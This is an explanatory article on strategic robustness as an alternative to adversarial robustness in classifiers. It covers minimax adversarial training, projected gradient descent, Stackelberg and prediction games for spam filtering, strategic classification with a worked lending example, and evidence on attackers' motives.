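# Training classifiers against self-interested manipulation: strategic robustness as an alternative to adversarial robustness

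## Background: manipulated inputs and adversarial training

Strategic robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to serve their own goal. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) proposed it in *Adversaries with Incentives* as an alternative to adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand an opponent who gains from any error. Adversarial robustness grew out of computer security. Vorobeychik recounts in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that early work dealt with spam filters and malware detectors, and that interest spread in the mid-2010s, when researchers found that noise too faint for a person to see could change an image classifier's answer. Adversarial training became the standard defence. Strategic training, the newer method, works mostly the same way but changes the assumption about what the opponent wants.

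### Classifiers, losses and attack budgets

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one of $K$ classes. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, with three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue). It computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset in this field, contains 60,000 photographs in ten classes, including dogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers.

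Training uses a loss, $\ell$, to measure how wrong an answer is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average over many inputs is the error rate. Because the 0-1 loss jumps between two values, it has no slope for an optimiser to follow. Engineers therefore train with a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class.

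A manipulated input is $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a change the opponent chooses. The size of $\delta$ must be limited, because otherwise the opponent could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer. The attack budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the opponent is assumed to be able to make, and $\Delta$ is the set of all changes within that budget. For images, the change is often measured by its L-infinity norm, which is the largest shift in any single pixel value, and a common limit is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the opponent can change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range.

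A claim of robustness holds only for changes within the stated budget, and such budgets are convenient but only loosely tied to real attackers. Vorobeychik attributes the choice among norms largely to the habits of different research communities, and notes that attackers often face other kinds of constraints. For example, a malware author cannot alter the features that make the program do its damage.

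Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated inputs that the classifier gets right. Adversarial accuracy, as defined by Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, is the probability that the classifier returns the true class for every point within the budget around an input. A single misclassified point makes the input count as wrong, and the points include the input itself, so adversarial accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. It can be much lower. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, report an adversarially trained image model whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.04% on clean images and only 43.60% under attack. The second figure is an upper limit on the model's adversarial accuracy, because a more thorough search might have found harmful changes that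 this attack missed.

### The minimax objective

Ordinary training looks for the classifier with the smallest average loss on inputs as they come. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside the average:

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(y,\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The term $\ell(y, f(x+\delta))$ is the loss on the manipulated input, measured against the true class $y$, which the manipulation does not change. The maximum over $\delta$ represents the opponent, who picks the allowed change that makes this loss largest. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the opponent picks a separate change for each input, with full knowledge of the input, its true class and the classifier. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over pairs of inputs and classes from the distribution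 $D$, or in practice over the training set. The minimum over $f$ represents the defender, who chooses the classifier with the smallest average worst-case loss from those available, typically all settings of the weights of one neural network.

With the 0-1 loss, the quantity in the formula equals one minus adversarial accuracy, so a solution would have the highest adversarial accuracy attainable. A smooth surrogate loss weakens that link. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the surrogate is an upper bound on the error. The defender limits the error by lowering this bound, but the opponent can raise it without causing an error.

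In a ten-class case adapted from their example, suppose one change to the input leaves the model with 11% of its probability on the true class, 9% on one other class and 10% on each of the rest. The answer is still right, although the cross-entropy is about 2.2. A different change puts 49% on the true class and 51% on a wrong one, which makes the answer wrong with a cross-entropy of only about 0.7. An opponent who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first change and fail to cause an error.

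To fix this, they have the opponent maximise the margin by which a wrong class outscores the true one, trying each wrong class in turn, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. "Non-zero-sum" in their title refers to these two different objectives. Their proposal repairs adversarial training but keeps its assumption that the opponent wants any error it can get.

### Projected gradient descent

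For a large network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, because the loss, seen as a function of $\delta$, has many separate peaks. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this use climbs the loss instead of descending it. With a budget $\varepsilon$ and a step size $\alpha$, it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
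2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Its sign tells whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set: where a value now differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$, cut the difference back to $\varepsilon$, and trim any value that has left the valid pixel range.
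5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, and return the final image as the manipulated input.

Wang and colleagues use a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, which have long been common settings. Four steps in one direction are enough to reach the limit, and any further steps adjust the direction. They test with attacks of 20 and 100 steps.

Adversarial training runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, updates the weights once on the manipulated images, and repeats both steps with the next batch. It runs PGD anew each time because changes crafted against the old weights may no longer work. Each round of PGD needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so with ten rounds, one update takes about eleven such pairs of passes instead of one.

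This alternation does not depend on how the manipulated inputs are produced. Vorobeychik stresses that they can come from any model of the opponent, including one that imitates the behaviour of human attackers. Strategic training uses this freedom to choose the opponent model.

### A zero-sum game in which the defender moves first

The minimax objective describes a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The defender wants the classifier's loss to be low, and the opponent wants it to be high. This implies that the opponent values errors for their own sake. If we write the opponent's gains as a utility matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each answer, every wrong answer has utility 1 and every right answer has utility 0. On CIFAR-10, the defender must therefore guard each picture against nine wrong classes at once.

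In return, the defender is guaranteed that no opponent with the same budget, whatever its purpose, can push accuracy below adversarial accuracy. This holds because the maximum ranges over every change in $\Delta$.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and then chooses a best response, the strategy that benefits the follower most. Here the defender leads by fixing the classifier, and the opponent follows by tailoring each input change to that classifier. This order fits deployment, where the model stays the same from one query to the next while attackers study it. The defender's expected loss is at least as high as it would be if the opponent had to commit first.

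Gao and colleagues applied this reading to neural networks with a fixed structure and bounded weights. They proved that the game has an equilibrium and that the leader's equilibrium strategy solves the adversarial training objective. When the loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the true class's score, the equilibrium network also has the highest adversarial accuracy of any network with that structure. If the players move simultaneously, an equilibrium may not exist unless they can randomise. The theorem applies to the ideal solution, which training with PGD may well not reach.

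### Why robustness costs clean accuracy

Adversarially trained models usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. Many predictive patterns are faint enough for an opponent to erase or reverse within the budget, and adversarial training makes the model stop using them on every input, including the great majority that nobody has manipulated.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) gives the classic demonstration, using a task with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95. The other $d$ features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting $y$, but averaging all of them cancels most of the noise, and a classifier that uses this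 average is right more than 99% of the time.

An opponent with an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class. This moves the mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and the accuracy of the averaging classifier falls below 1%. The opponent cannot reverse the sign of the strong feature, because that would take a shift of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore scores 95% with or without an opponent, but its clean accuracy is more than four points below that of the averaging classifier. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task has an adversarial accuracy of at most 19%. More data would not remove this trade-off, because it is a property of the data distribution. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*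 that such predictive but brittle features are widespread in standard datasets.

Recent work confirms that the loss of accuracy persists. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the adversarially trained models were less accurate by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Part of this gap may come from the training procedure and so be avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to a decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation budget can change the classifier's answer. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly affected robustness, and a suitable setting improved clean accuracy. They conclude that full-strength attacks on such images mostly complicate the boundary without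 any benefit.

Another part may come from the limits of the available classifiers. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied two-class problems in which the defender may draw a decision boundary of any shape. They proved that, under mild conditions on the data, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a distance of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the ideal boundary for clean inputs, and within order $\varepsilon$ if the ideal boundary is smooth.

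The 2018 example still holds, because the bound describes how the boundary's displacement shrinks with the budget, its constant depends on the data, and it measures the boundary's position, not the number of errors. The bound also gives little practical reassurance for images. Its finite-data version needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input values, and for a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255, the required number of samples would be thousands of digits long.

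These efforts to reduce the drawbacks of robustness all assume the same opponent, one who welcomes every error equally. Ehrenberg and colleagues start from a familiar example, a picture of a panda that a classifier labels a "gibbon" after a little noise is added. Showing that someone can cause this error doesn't show that anyone would want to. The attack budget describes what the opponent can do, but it doesn't specify which errors the opponent wants.

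## Why model the opponent as self-interested

Altering an input takes effort, so people who do it usually want something in return. Ehrenberg and colleagues assume that real opponents are much more likely to pursue their own interests than to oppose the classifier in every case. A defender who knows something about those interests, even something general, should therefore use that knowledge in training.

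### Which errors are worth causing

In the simplest examples, the classes are ordered from low to high. Sellers on an online marketplace may doctor a listing so that the platform's classifier classifies the product as better or more expensive than it is, but they have no reason to make it look worse or cheaper. Similarly, an impersonator trying to get past a security check wants a higher clearance level, not a lower one.

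Suppose the marketplace sorts products into five quality grades. The seller of a grade-two product gains if the classifier assigns it grade three, four or five, so the defender doesn't need to guard against the seller trying to get it classified as grade one. The seller of a top-grade product has nothing to gain from an attack. A rival who could alter the listing would want the product graded too low, so the defender also needs to know who can alter the input.

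An attacker who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic also prefers some errors to others. Making a car's software read "stop" as "yield" could send the car into a junction, while making it read "no left turn" as "right turn only" achieves much less, since the car won't turn left in either case. In this literature, "self-interested" means only that the opponent has a goal, which may be money, access or damage.

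Knowing that an opponent is hostile isn't enough to predict which errors they will try to cause. Ehrenberg and colleagues point out that an attacker who fears detection may prefer mild errors, such as mistaking one car model for another, because they are harder to notice. An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible may prefer that the classifier mistake a car for a toaster oven.

Modeling the opponent as self-interested is meant to make the classifier more accurate. If no plausible opponent gains from having a dog mistaken for a truck, the classifier can keep using the faint patterns that distinguish dogs from trucks, which adversarial training would make it give up. The model still includes the zero-sum adversary as a special case, an opponent who values all errors equally.

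### Spam filtering with two sets of payoffs

The idea is older than the study of adversarial images. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game in which each side has its own gains and costs. Their experiments used these payoffs:

| Message and verdict | Filter's payoff | Spammer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Spam, delivered | −1 | 20 |
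| Legitimate, delivered | 1 | 0 |
| Legitimate, blocked | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

The game between the spammer and the filter is not zero-sum, because the filter's worst error, blocking a legitimate message, gains the spammer nothing. The spammer also won't make changes to a message that cost more than delivery is worth. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words, at a cost of 1 each, and can add about 20 before the total cost exceeds the value of delivery.

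The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a weight based on how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. It blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. The spammer's best response is to add the most innocent-looking words until the total falls below the threshold, or to leave the message alone if the changes aren't worth making.

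Dalvi and colleagues then worked out the filter's best response. For each incoming message, the filter identifies which original spam messages the spammer would have disguised as that message. It adds up their probabilities to get the probability that a spammer would send it.

They tested both filters on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set at 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 spam messages, while the filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. The manipulation helped the second filter because a spammer who disguises everything rarely sends an undisguised message, so the filter can be more lenient towards mail that resembles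 ordinary spam. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the second filter missed 164.

These numbers show how much a correct model of the opponent can help, but they are not evidence about real spammers, because the simulated spammer behaved as the filter assumed. Each side knew the other's payoffs, and the spammer thought the filter was unaware of the manipulation. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words that the spammer had overused became suspicious, the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again.

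Later researchers objected most to the assumption that the attacker and defender know everything about each other. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about one to attack it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) argued that the defender is also unlikely to know the attacker's payoffs, because attackers try to conceal information. They recommended that the defender put a probability distribution over the attacker's possible goals and beliefs, and prepare for the attacks it predicts.

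### Prediction games with separate cost functions

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) argues against the zero-sum assumption. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch nearly all spam and block almost no legitimate mail. These goals conflict but are not exact opposites, and a provider that treats them as such will be too pessimistic about what the fraudster does.

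In their model the filter moves first, and the senders see it before they alter their messages. The filter gives each message $x$ a score $f(x)$, where a positive score means spam. The true class $y$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail, and $x_i'$ is the altered version of message $x_i$. In one version of the game the two sides minimise these costs:

$$\text{Filter:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i f(x_i')}\big)+\frac{\rho_F}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

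$$\text{Senders:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log\!\big(1+e^{f(x_i')}\big)+\frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_{i}\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert^2$$

The filter's first term is its loss on the altered messages, and its second penalizes large weights $w$. The senders' first term is high when messages get high spam scores, whatever their true class, because every sender wants delivery. Their second term is a penalty that grows with the size of the change to a message, and it replaces the fixed limit that an attack budget would set.

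For a spam message, the filter's first term favors a high score and the sender's favors a low one. For a legitimate message, $y_i=-1$ and the two terms are identical, so both favor a low score. In the responses Brückner and Scheffer computed, at the lowest penalty on changes they report, senders added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, but added only 1.4 words to each legitimate message and deleted 1.6. With a penalty sixteen times higher, senders left legitimate mail alone and still made about 16 changes to each spam message.

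To test the method on real mail, Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on old messages and ran them on later ones from four collections, the longest of which covered seven years. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that were spam. The filter with the cost functions above did significantly better than the filter from a worst-case version of the same game in 48 comparisons and significantly worse in 9. The worst-case filter still beat ordinary logistic regression, which doesn't model an opponent at all, in 29 comparisons and never lost to it.

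This is better evidence than a simulation because real senders wrote the later messages, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the assumed motive, since spam changes for many reasons besides the filter. The worst-case game also lacks the mathematical properties that make the other versions easy to solve, which may have hurt its results. An older worst-case method did much better, with 18 wins and 30 losses against the same filter. On the collection that covered only a few months, most methods performed about equally well.

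A companion paper, *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012), drops the assumption that senders see the filter first. Both sides instead choose at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. This is a sensible guide only if both sides act rationally and know each other's costs, and there is exactly one equilibrium. If there are two and each side picks a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. For the logistic costs above, $\rho_F\rho_S\geq 1$ is sufficient for a single equilibrium, which roughly means that large weights and large changes are penalized heavily enough.

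In the 2011 preprint of that paper, Brückner and colleagues also compared the filters on unaltered mail from a commercial email provider, where ordinary logistic regression had an F-measure of 0.957 and the equilibrium filter 0.924. When senders played their equilibrium strategy, logistic regression fell to 0.912 and the equilibrium filter scored 0.925. Modelling the opponent as self-interested did not remove the trade-off between robustness and performance on clean inputs.

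They also had trouble estimating $\rho_S$, the penalty senders incur for changing their messages. They tried to estimate it from messages slightly newer than the training data, but the value of $\rho_S$ hardly affected performance on those messages. It mattered much more for later mail, which a defender doesn't yet have. They concluded that $\rho_S$ is hard to estimate without labelled examples of the future mail or some other knowledge of the senders.

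In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a version of these games in which each example has both a true label and a label the data provider wants it to receive. As in the earlier games, the provider is penalized for changing the features. For squared losses, their algorithm quickly finds the learner's best strategy, even with very many features.

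Ehrenberg and colleagues extended this approach to images and to many classes. They also drew on strategic classification, in which people such as loan applicants change their own features to get a favourable decision. Most of that work deals with two classes, linear classifiers and tabular data. With two classes, each input has only one wrong answer, so the defender only has to know whether the opponent wants it. There are many more possibilities for which errors the opponent wants when there are ten or a hundred classes.

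### Two meanings of "non-zero-sum"

The games above are non-zero-sum because the players' goals differ without being directly opposed. Robey and colleagues also use "non-zero-sum" to describe adversarial training, but their opponent still wants any error, and its objective differs from the defender's only because of the surrogate loss.

The two uses differ in what would happen if engineers could train directly on the 0-1 loss. The game that Robey and colleagues study would become zero-sum again, since both formulas stand in for the same error rate. The game that Ehrenberg and colleagues study would still not be zero-sum, because if the opponent wants dogs taken for cats, a dog taken for a truck counts as an error for the defender but gains the opponent nothing.

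The results also concern different questions. Robey and colleagues addressed robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks during training and then falls. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell from 46.7% at its best point to 39.9% at the end of training. With their method, it fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. The gain came from a better search for harmful changes, so it isn't evidence about whether defenders should ignore some errors.

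The two ideas are compatible. A defender who knows the opponent's target classes could run Robey and colleagues' class-by-class search over those classes alone.

### What is known about attackers' motives

The case for strategic training depends on what attackers want, and there is little evidence about the motives of people who attack classifiers. General statistics on the motives behind computer crime are not a substitute, because they cover crimes such as password theft, which may not involve a classifier.

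In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris looked for attacks that happened outside research settings and with harmful intent. They reviewed the case studies in MITRE Atlas, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, along with well-known papers that present their attacks as practical. Many of the supposedly real-world cases did not meet both conditions, often because researchers had carried out the attack or because it was unclear who would want to carry it out.

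When an attacker's motive is easy to see, it suggests which errors the attacker would want a classifier to make. A criminal would want malware or spam to pass as harmless, and would have little obvious use for getting harmless files or emails flagged. Two attacks on commercial products caused the first kind of error. In one, people reverse-engineered a list of trusted files in the antivirus product Cylance and copied strings from it into malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless. In the other, people got past Proofpoint's spam filter after studying data that it left in emails. But a third party carried out the Cylance attack and reported it to the company, so that case shows only what a criminal could gain from such an attack.

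Other attacks make less sense once we consider what the attacker wants. Researchers designed a printed patch that stops face recognition when worn on a hat. Raff and colleagues object that anyone who saw such a conspicuous sticker would know the wearer had something to hide. Attackers may also have an easier way to get what they want. Someone who wants a false cancer diagnosis on file could alter the medical record instead of the scan.

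This reasoning suggests that many classifiers need no robust training at all, and Raff and colleagues give a simple calculation of when they do. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that attacks have no effect on the robust one, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the extra cost of training, robustness then pays only if

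$$z < A\,p$$

For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the acceptable loss is 0.95 percentage points. Bunzel measured average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points. The smallest would be acceptable only if attacks made up at least 4% of inputs, and the largest only if they made up at least 18%. The acceptable loss is larger when attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. A borrower who gets a loan through a bank's error may give the money back, but a fraudster will move it out of reach. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary error, the same calculation allows a loss of 8.7 points at an attack rate of 1%. Strategic training is meant to reduce $z$, which would make protection worthwhile at lower attack rates.

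Some opponents do want errors of any kind. Rios Insua and colleagues list attackers' goals that range from making money to damaging a reputation and causing deaths. They distinguish attacks that push particular inputs towards a chosen answer from attacks that raise the error rate until the system is unusable. A hostile state that wants an army to stop trusting its image recognition would use the second kind, and the zero-sum model describes that state well. Some people also value the failure itself. Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages, perhaps only to embarrass the company, although they did this by influencing what the system learned, not by altering inputs to a finished classifier.

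Even a profit-seeking opponent may have wider interests than the defender assumes. In the payoffs that Dalvi and colleagues used, a spammer gains nothing when the filter blocks legitimate mail. But if the filter blocked enough of it, users might switch the filter off, and the spammer would gain a great deal. A utility matrix that counts only the immediate value of each error leaves out this gain.

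### The security objection

Security engineers have a general reason to distrust defences that depend on an opponent's motives. A defender cannot observe those motives, and they may change after the classifier is in use, when new attackers appear or old ones find a new way to make money. Strategic training gives up the guarantee against every opponent within the attack budget, so it may fail badly if an opponent does not behave as assumed. In early work on prediction games, Brückner and Scheffer warn that if the filter plays a Nash equilibrium and the sender departs from it, both may do arbitrarily badly.

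Defenders of the strategic approach can reply that adversarial training also rests on an assumption, the choice of budget and norm. A model trained against shifts of 8 levels per pixel is not guaranteed to withstand a sticker that completely changes a small part of the picture. Rios Insua and colleagues note that researchers have urged the field to move beyond norms for this reason, towards more realistic attacks such as these patches. Both approaches can fail when an attacker doesn't behave as assumed, whether by exceeding an L-infinity limit or by wanting something the defender didn't expect.

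No defence holds against every opponent, so a defender always has to judge which assumptions are reasonable. Strategic training keeps the budget and the norm, with all their limits, and adds an assumption about the opponent's motives. A strategically trained model can therefore fail against a change outside the budget, such as a sticker, just as an adversarially trained one can. It can also fail within the budget if the opponent wants an error that the defender assumed no opponent would want.

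The assumption that the opponent is self-interested needs its own justification, which is stronger in some applications than in others. A marketplace where only sellers can edit their listings has good reason to think that few people will try to make a product look worse, but an army whose enemy would welcome any mistake has no similar reason to rule out some manipulations. Ehrenberg and colleagues allow for cases in between by letting the defender prepare for a set of possible incentives. The less the defender knows, the larger the set should be, and if it includes every possible utility matrix, strategic training becomes adversarial training.

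## The opponent's utility and its best response

To train against a self-interested opponent, the defender needs a formula for what the opponent will do. It uses a utility $u(y,y')$, the opponent's gain when an input of true class $y$ gets the answer $y'$, and a cost $c(x,x')$, the price of changing the input from $x$ to $x'$. The best response to a classifier $f$ is the changed input that leaves the largest gain after costs:

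$$x^*=\arg\max_{x'}\ \big[\,u(y,f(x'))-c(x,x')\,\big]$$

The defender then looks for the classifier with the smallest average loss on the inputs $x^*$. An attack budget is the special case in which changes within the limit carry no penalty and larger changes are ruled out. The opponent then takes the answer with the highest utility among those it can reach. Ehrenberg and colleagues use this version.

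### When everyone wants to be accepted

The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). Its opening example is a school that uses a machine to select students. The number of books in a child's home is a useful feature because children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. It stops being useful when parents learn of it and buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

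The model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier $f$ that outputs $+1$ (accept) or $-1$ (reject). Contestant sees $f$, changes the features from $x$ to $x'$, and receives $f(x')-c(x,x')$, where $c(x,x')$ is the cost of the change. Jury's payoff is the probability that $f(x')$ matches the true class of the original features $x$, because changing the features doesn't change the true class, just as buying books doesn't make a child a better student.

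Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. Someone whom the classifier already accepts therefore does not move. Anyone else finds the lowest-cost point that the classifier accepts and moves there if the cost is less than 2. The cost function thus limits how far people will move, which acts as a budget for manipulation.

Some of the people who move deserve to be accepted. When a truly positive person pays to cross the boundary, the classifier ends up with the right answer, so that person is working with Jury. This is why Hardt and colleagues think zero-sum games fit the problem badly: a good student's admission to a good college benefits both sides. (They count the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues among the zero-sum models, although its payoffs were not directly opposed.)

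Researchers still use the model, with variations. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) replace the cost with a graph showing which feature values each person can reach. They observe that strategic behaviour harms the learner only when the true class is negative.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score $x$, spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Applicants with $x\geq 0.5$ will repay, so their true class is positive. Anyone can shift their score by up to 0.2 without changing whether they will repay. The lender accepts every score at or above a threshold.

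With a threshold of 0.5 and no manipulation, the lender makes no errors. If applicants want to be accepted, those between 0.3 and 0.5 move up to the threshold, and the lender wrongly accepts a fifth of all applicants. A hostile opponent who controls the scores would do this and also push the applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 below the threshold, which raises the error from 0.2 to 0.4.

Suppose the lender raises the threshold to 0.7. Without manipulation, the lender wrongly rejects everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. But if applicants want to be accepted, these people move up to 0.7, while nobody below 0.5 can get that far, so the error is zero. A hostile opponent would leave the people between 0.5 and 0.7 where they are, since the lender already misclassifies them, and would push those between 0.7 and 0.9 below the threshold.

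| Who changes the scores | Error at threshold 0.5 | Error at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.2 |
| Applicants who want acceptance | 0.2 | 0 |
| A hostile opponent | 0.4 | 0.4 |

No classifier can bring the error rate under the hostile opponent below 0.4. For example, the opponent can move a truly negative applicant at 0.2 and a truly positive one at 0.6 to the same score, 0.4, where any label is wrong for one of them. The same holds for every pair of scores $x$ and $x+0.4$ with $x$ between 0.1 and 0.5. These pairs make up 80% of applicants, and at least half of those applicants are misclassified.

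A lender who assumes a zero-sum game therefore has no reason to choose the perfect solution, a threshold of 0.7, because every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 has the same worst-case error. If the lender breaks the tie by clean accuracy, it chooses 0.5, and self-interested applicants then cause an avoidable error of 0.2.

However, the perfect solution has a clean accuracy of only 80%, compared with 100% for the threshold of 0.5. If applicants never learn the threshold and so don't move, the lender turns away 40% of the people who would have repaid. Here strategic training lowers the clean accuracy it is meant to preserve, because the classifier relies on applicants to manipulate their scores.

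It also relies on applicants moving as far as the lender expects. If they can move only 0.1, those between 0.5 and 0.6 can't reach the threshold of 0.7, and the lender wrongly rejects them. If they can move 0.3, the lender wrongly accepts those between 0.4 and 0.5. Either way the error is 0.1. Overestimating the budget does as much harm here as underestimating it, whereas in adversarial training, overestimating it lowers accuracy but the guarantee still holds.

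### Raising the threshold in general

Hardt and colleagues showed that a raised threshold is the best solution for a broad class of costs. Suppose every set of features $x$ has a value $g(x)$, and a move costs the increase in $g$, or nothing if $g$ falls. Going from 50 books to 100, for instance, costs the price of 50 books. Jury then needs to consider only $g$, because applicants who move to get accepted will choose the accepted point that costs least to reach. If Jury accepts everyone with $g$ of at least $t$, it admits those whose original $g$ was above $t-2$. Jury therefore finds the cut in $g$ that best separates the classes in the training data and publishes a threshold 2 higher.

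"Strategic Classification" tested its method on 7,076 short user reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The cost function reflected what a spammer would lose by altering a review. Adding words does little harm, but removing a link or a phone number can defeat the purpose of the message. To test the effect of a wrong model, the experiment trained the classifier with one cost function, computed the spammers' responses with another, and varied how far the spammers would go. The classifier beat a standard linear one even with substantial errors in the assumed cost function and only a little manipulation. This is some reassurance about misjudging how far spammers will go, but the simulated spammers always chose their best response, and real ones may not.

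*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier's social burden as the average cost that truly positive people must bear to be accepted. Assuming that it takes work to look better qualified but none to look worse, the paper proves that any classifier that is more accurate than the ordinary threshold after people respond also imposes a larger burden.

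In the lending example, let the cost be the distance moved. At a threshold of 0.5, the burden is zero. At 0.7, 40% of the truly positive applicants must move, by an average of 0.1, so the burden is 0.04. A threshold of 0.6 would reduce the burden to 0.01 and leave an error of 0.1. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose an intermediate threshold like this, partly because the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

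With many features, the threshold becomes a boundary, and the best response can be hard to compute. A linear classifier accepts $x$ when $w\cdot x+b\geq 0$. Under Euclidean distance, the shortest path from a rejected point to acceptance runs in the direction of $w$ and has length $|w\cdot x+b|/\lVert w\rVert$, so it is easy to calculate whether a person will move and where. Neural networks have no such formula. The best response also jumps as the classifier changes, because a small shift in the boundary can put acceptance out of someone's reach, and gradient-based training handles such jumps poorly. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) says that most research on strategic classification has kept to linear models because best responses are hard to compute for non-linear ones.

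The same effect appears in networks when researchers can approximate the response well. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) describes a small network trained on a cluster of positive points with negative points nearby on one side. After ordinary training, the negative points could easily cross the boundary. Strategic training with a better approximation of the response placed the boundary farther from them, much as the lender moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7.

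### When people want different things

Some people want a negative answer from a classifier. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, simple rules determined who qualified for a test. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, point out that people who could work from home wanted to be tested, while some people on low incomes without paid leave did not, for fear of losing their wages. In their model, each person has a number $r$, which is how much more they value a positive answer than a negative one. It is negative for people who prefer a negative answer, and the larger its absolute value, the more a person will give up to get the answer they want.

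The cases discussed so far correspond to different values of $r$. If $r=0$ for everyone, nobody manipulates anything. If $r=1$ for everyone, all want acceptance, as in the lending example. If $r$ is 1 for truly negative people and $-1$ for truly positive ones, everyone wants to be misclassified, and the model describes a hostile opponent. Strategic and adversarial robustness therefore differ in this model only in the distribution of $r$.

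Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, add people who want the correct answer. Someone who uses a recommendation system, for example, wants it to predict their tastes accurately. The utilities of the three kinds of user differ by one condition:

| What the user wants | The user gains 1 when |
|---|---|
| A positive answer | $f(x')=1$ |
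| A wrong answer | $f(x')\neq y$ |
| The right answer | $f(x')=y$ |

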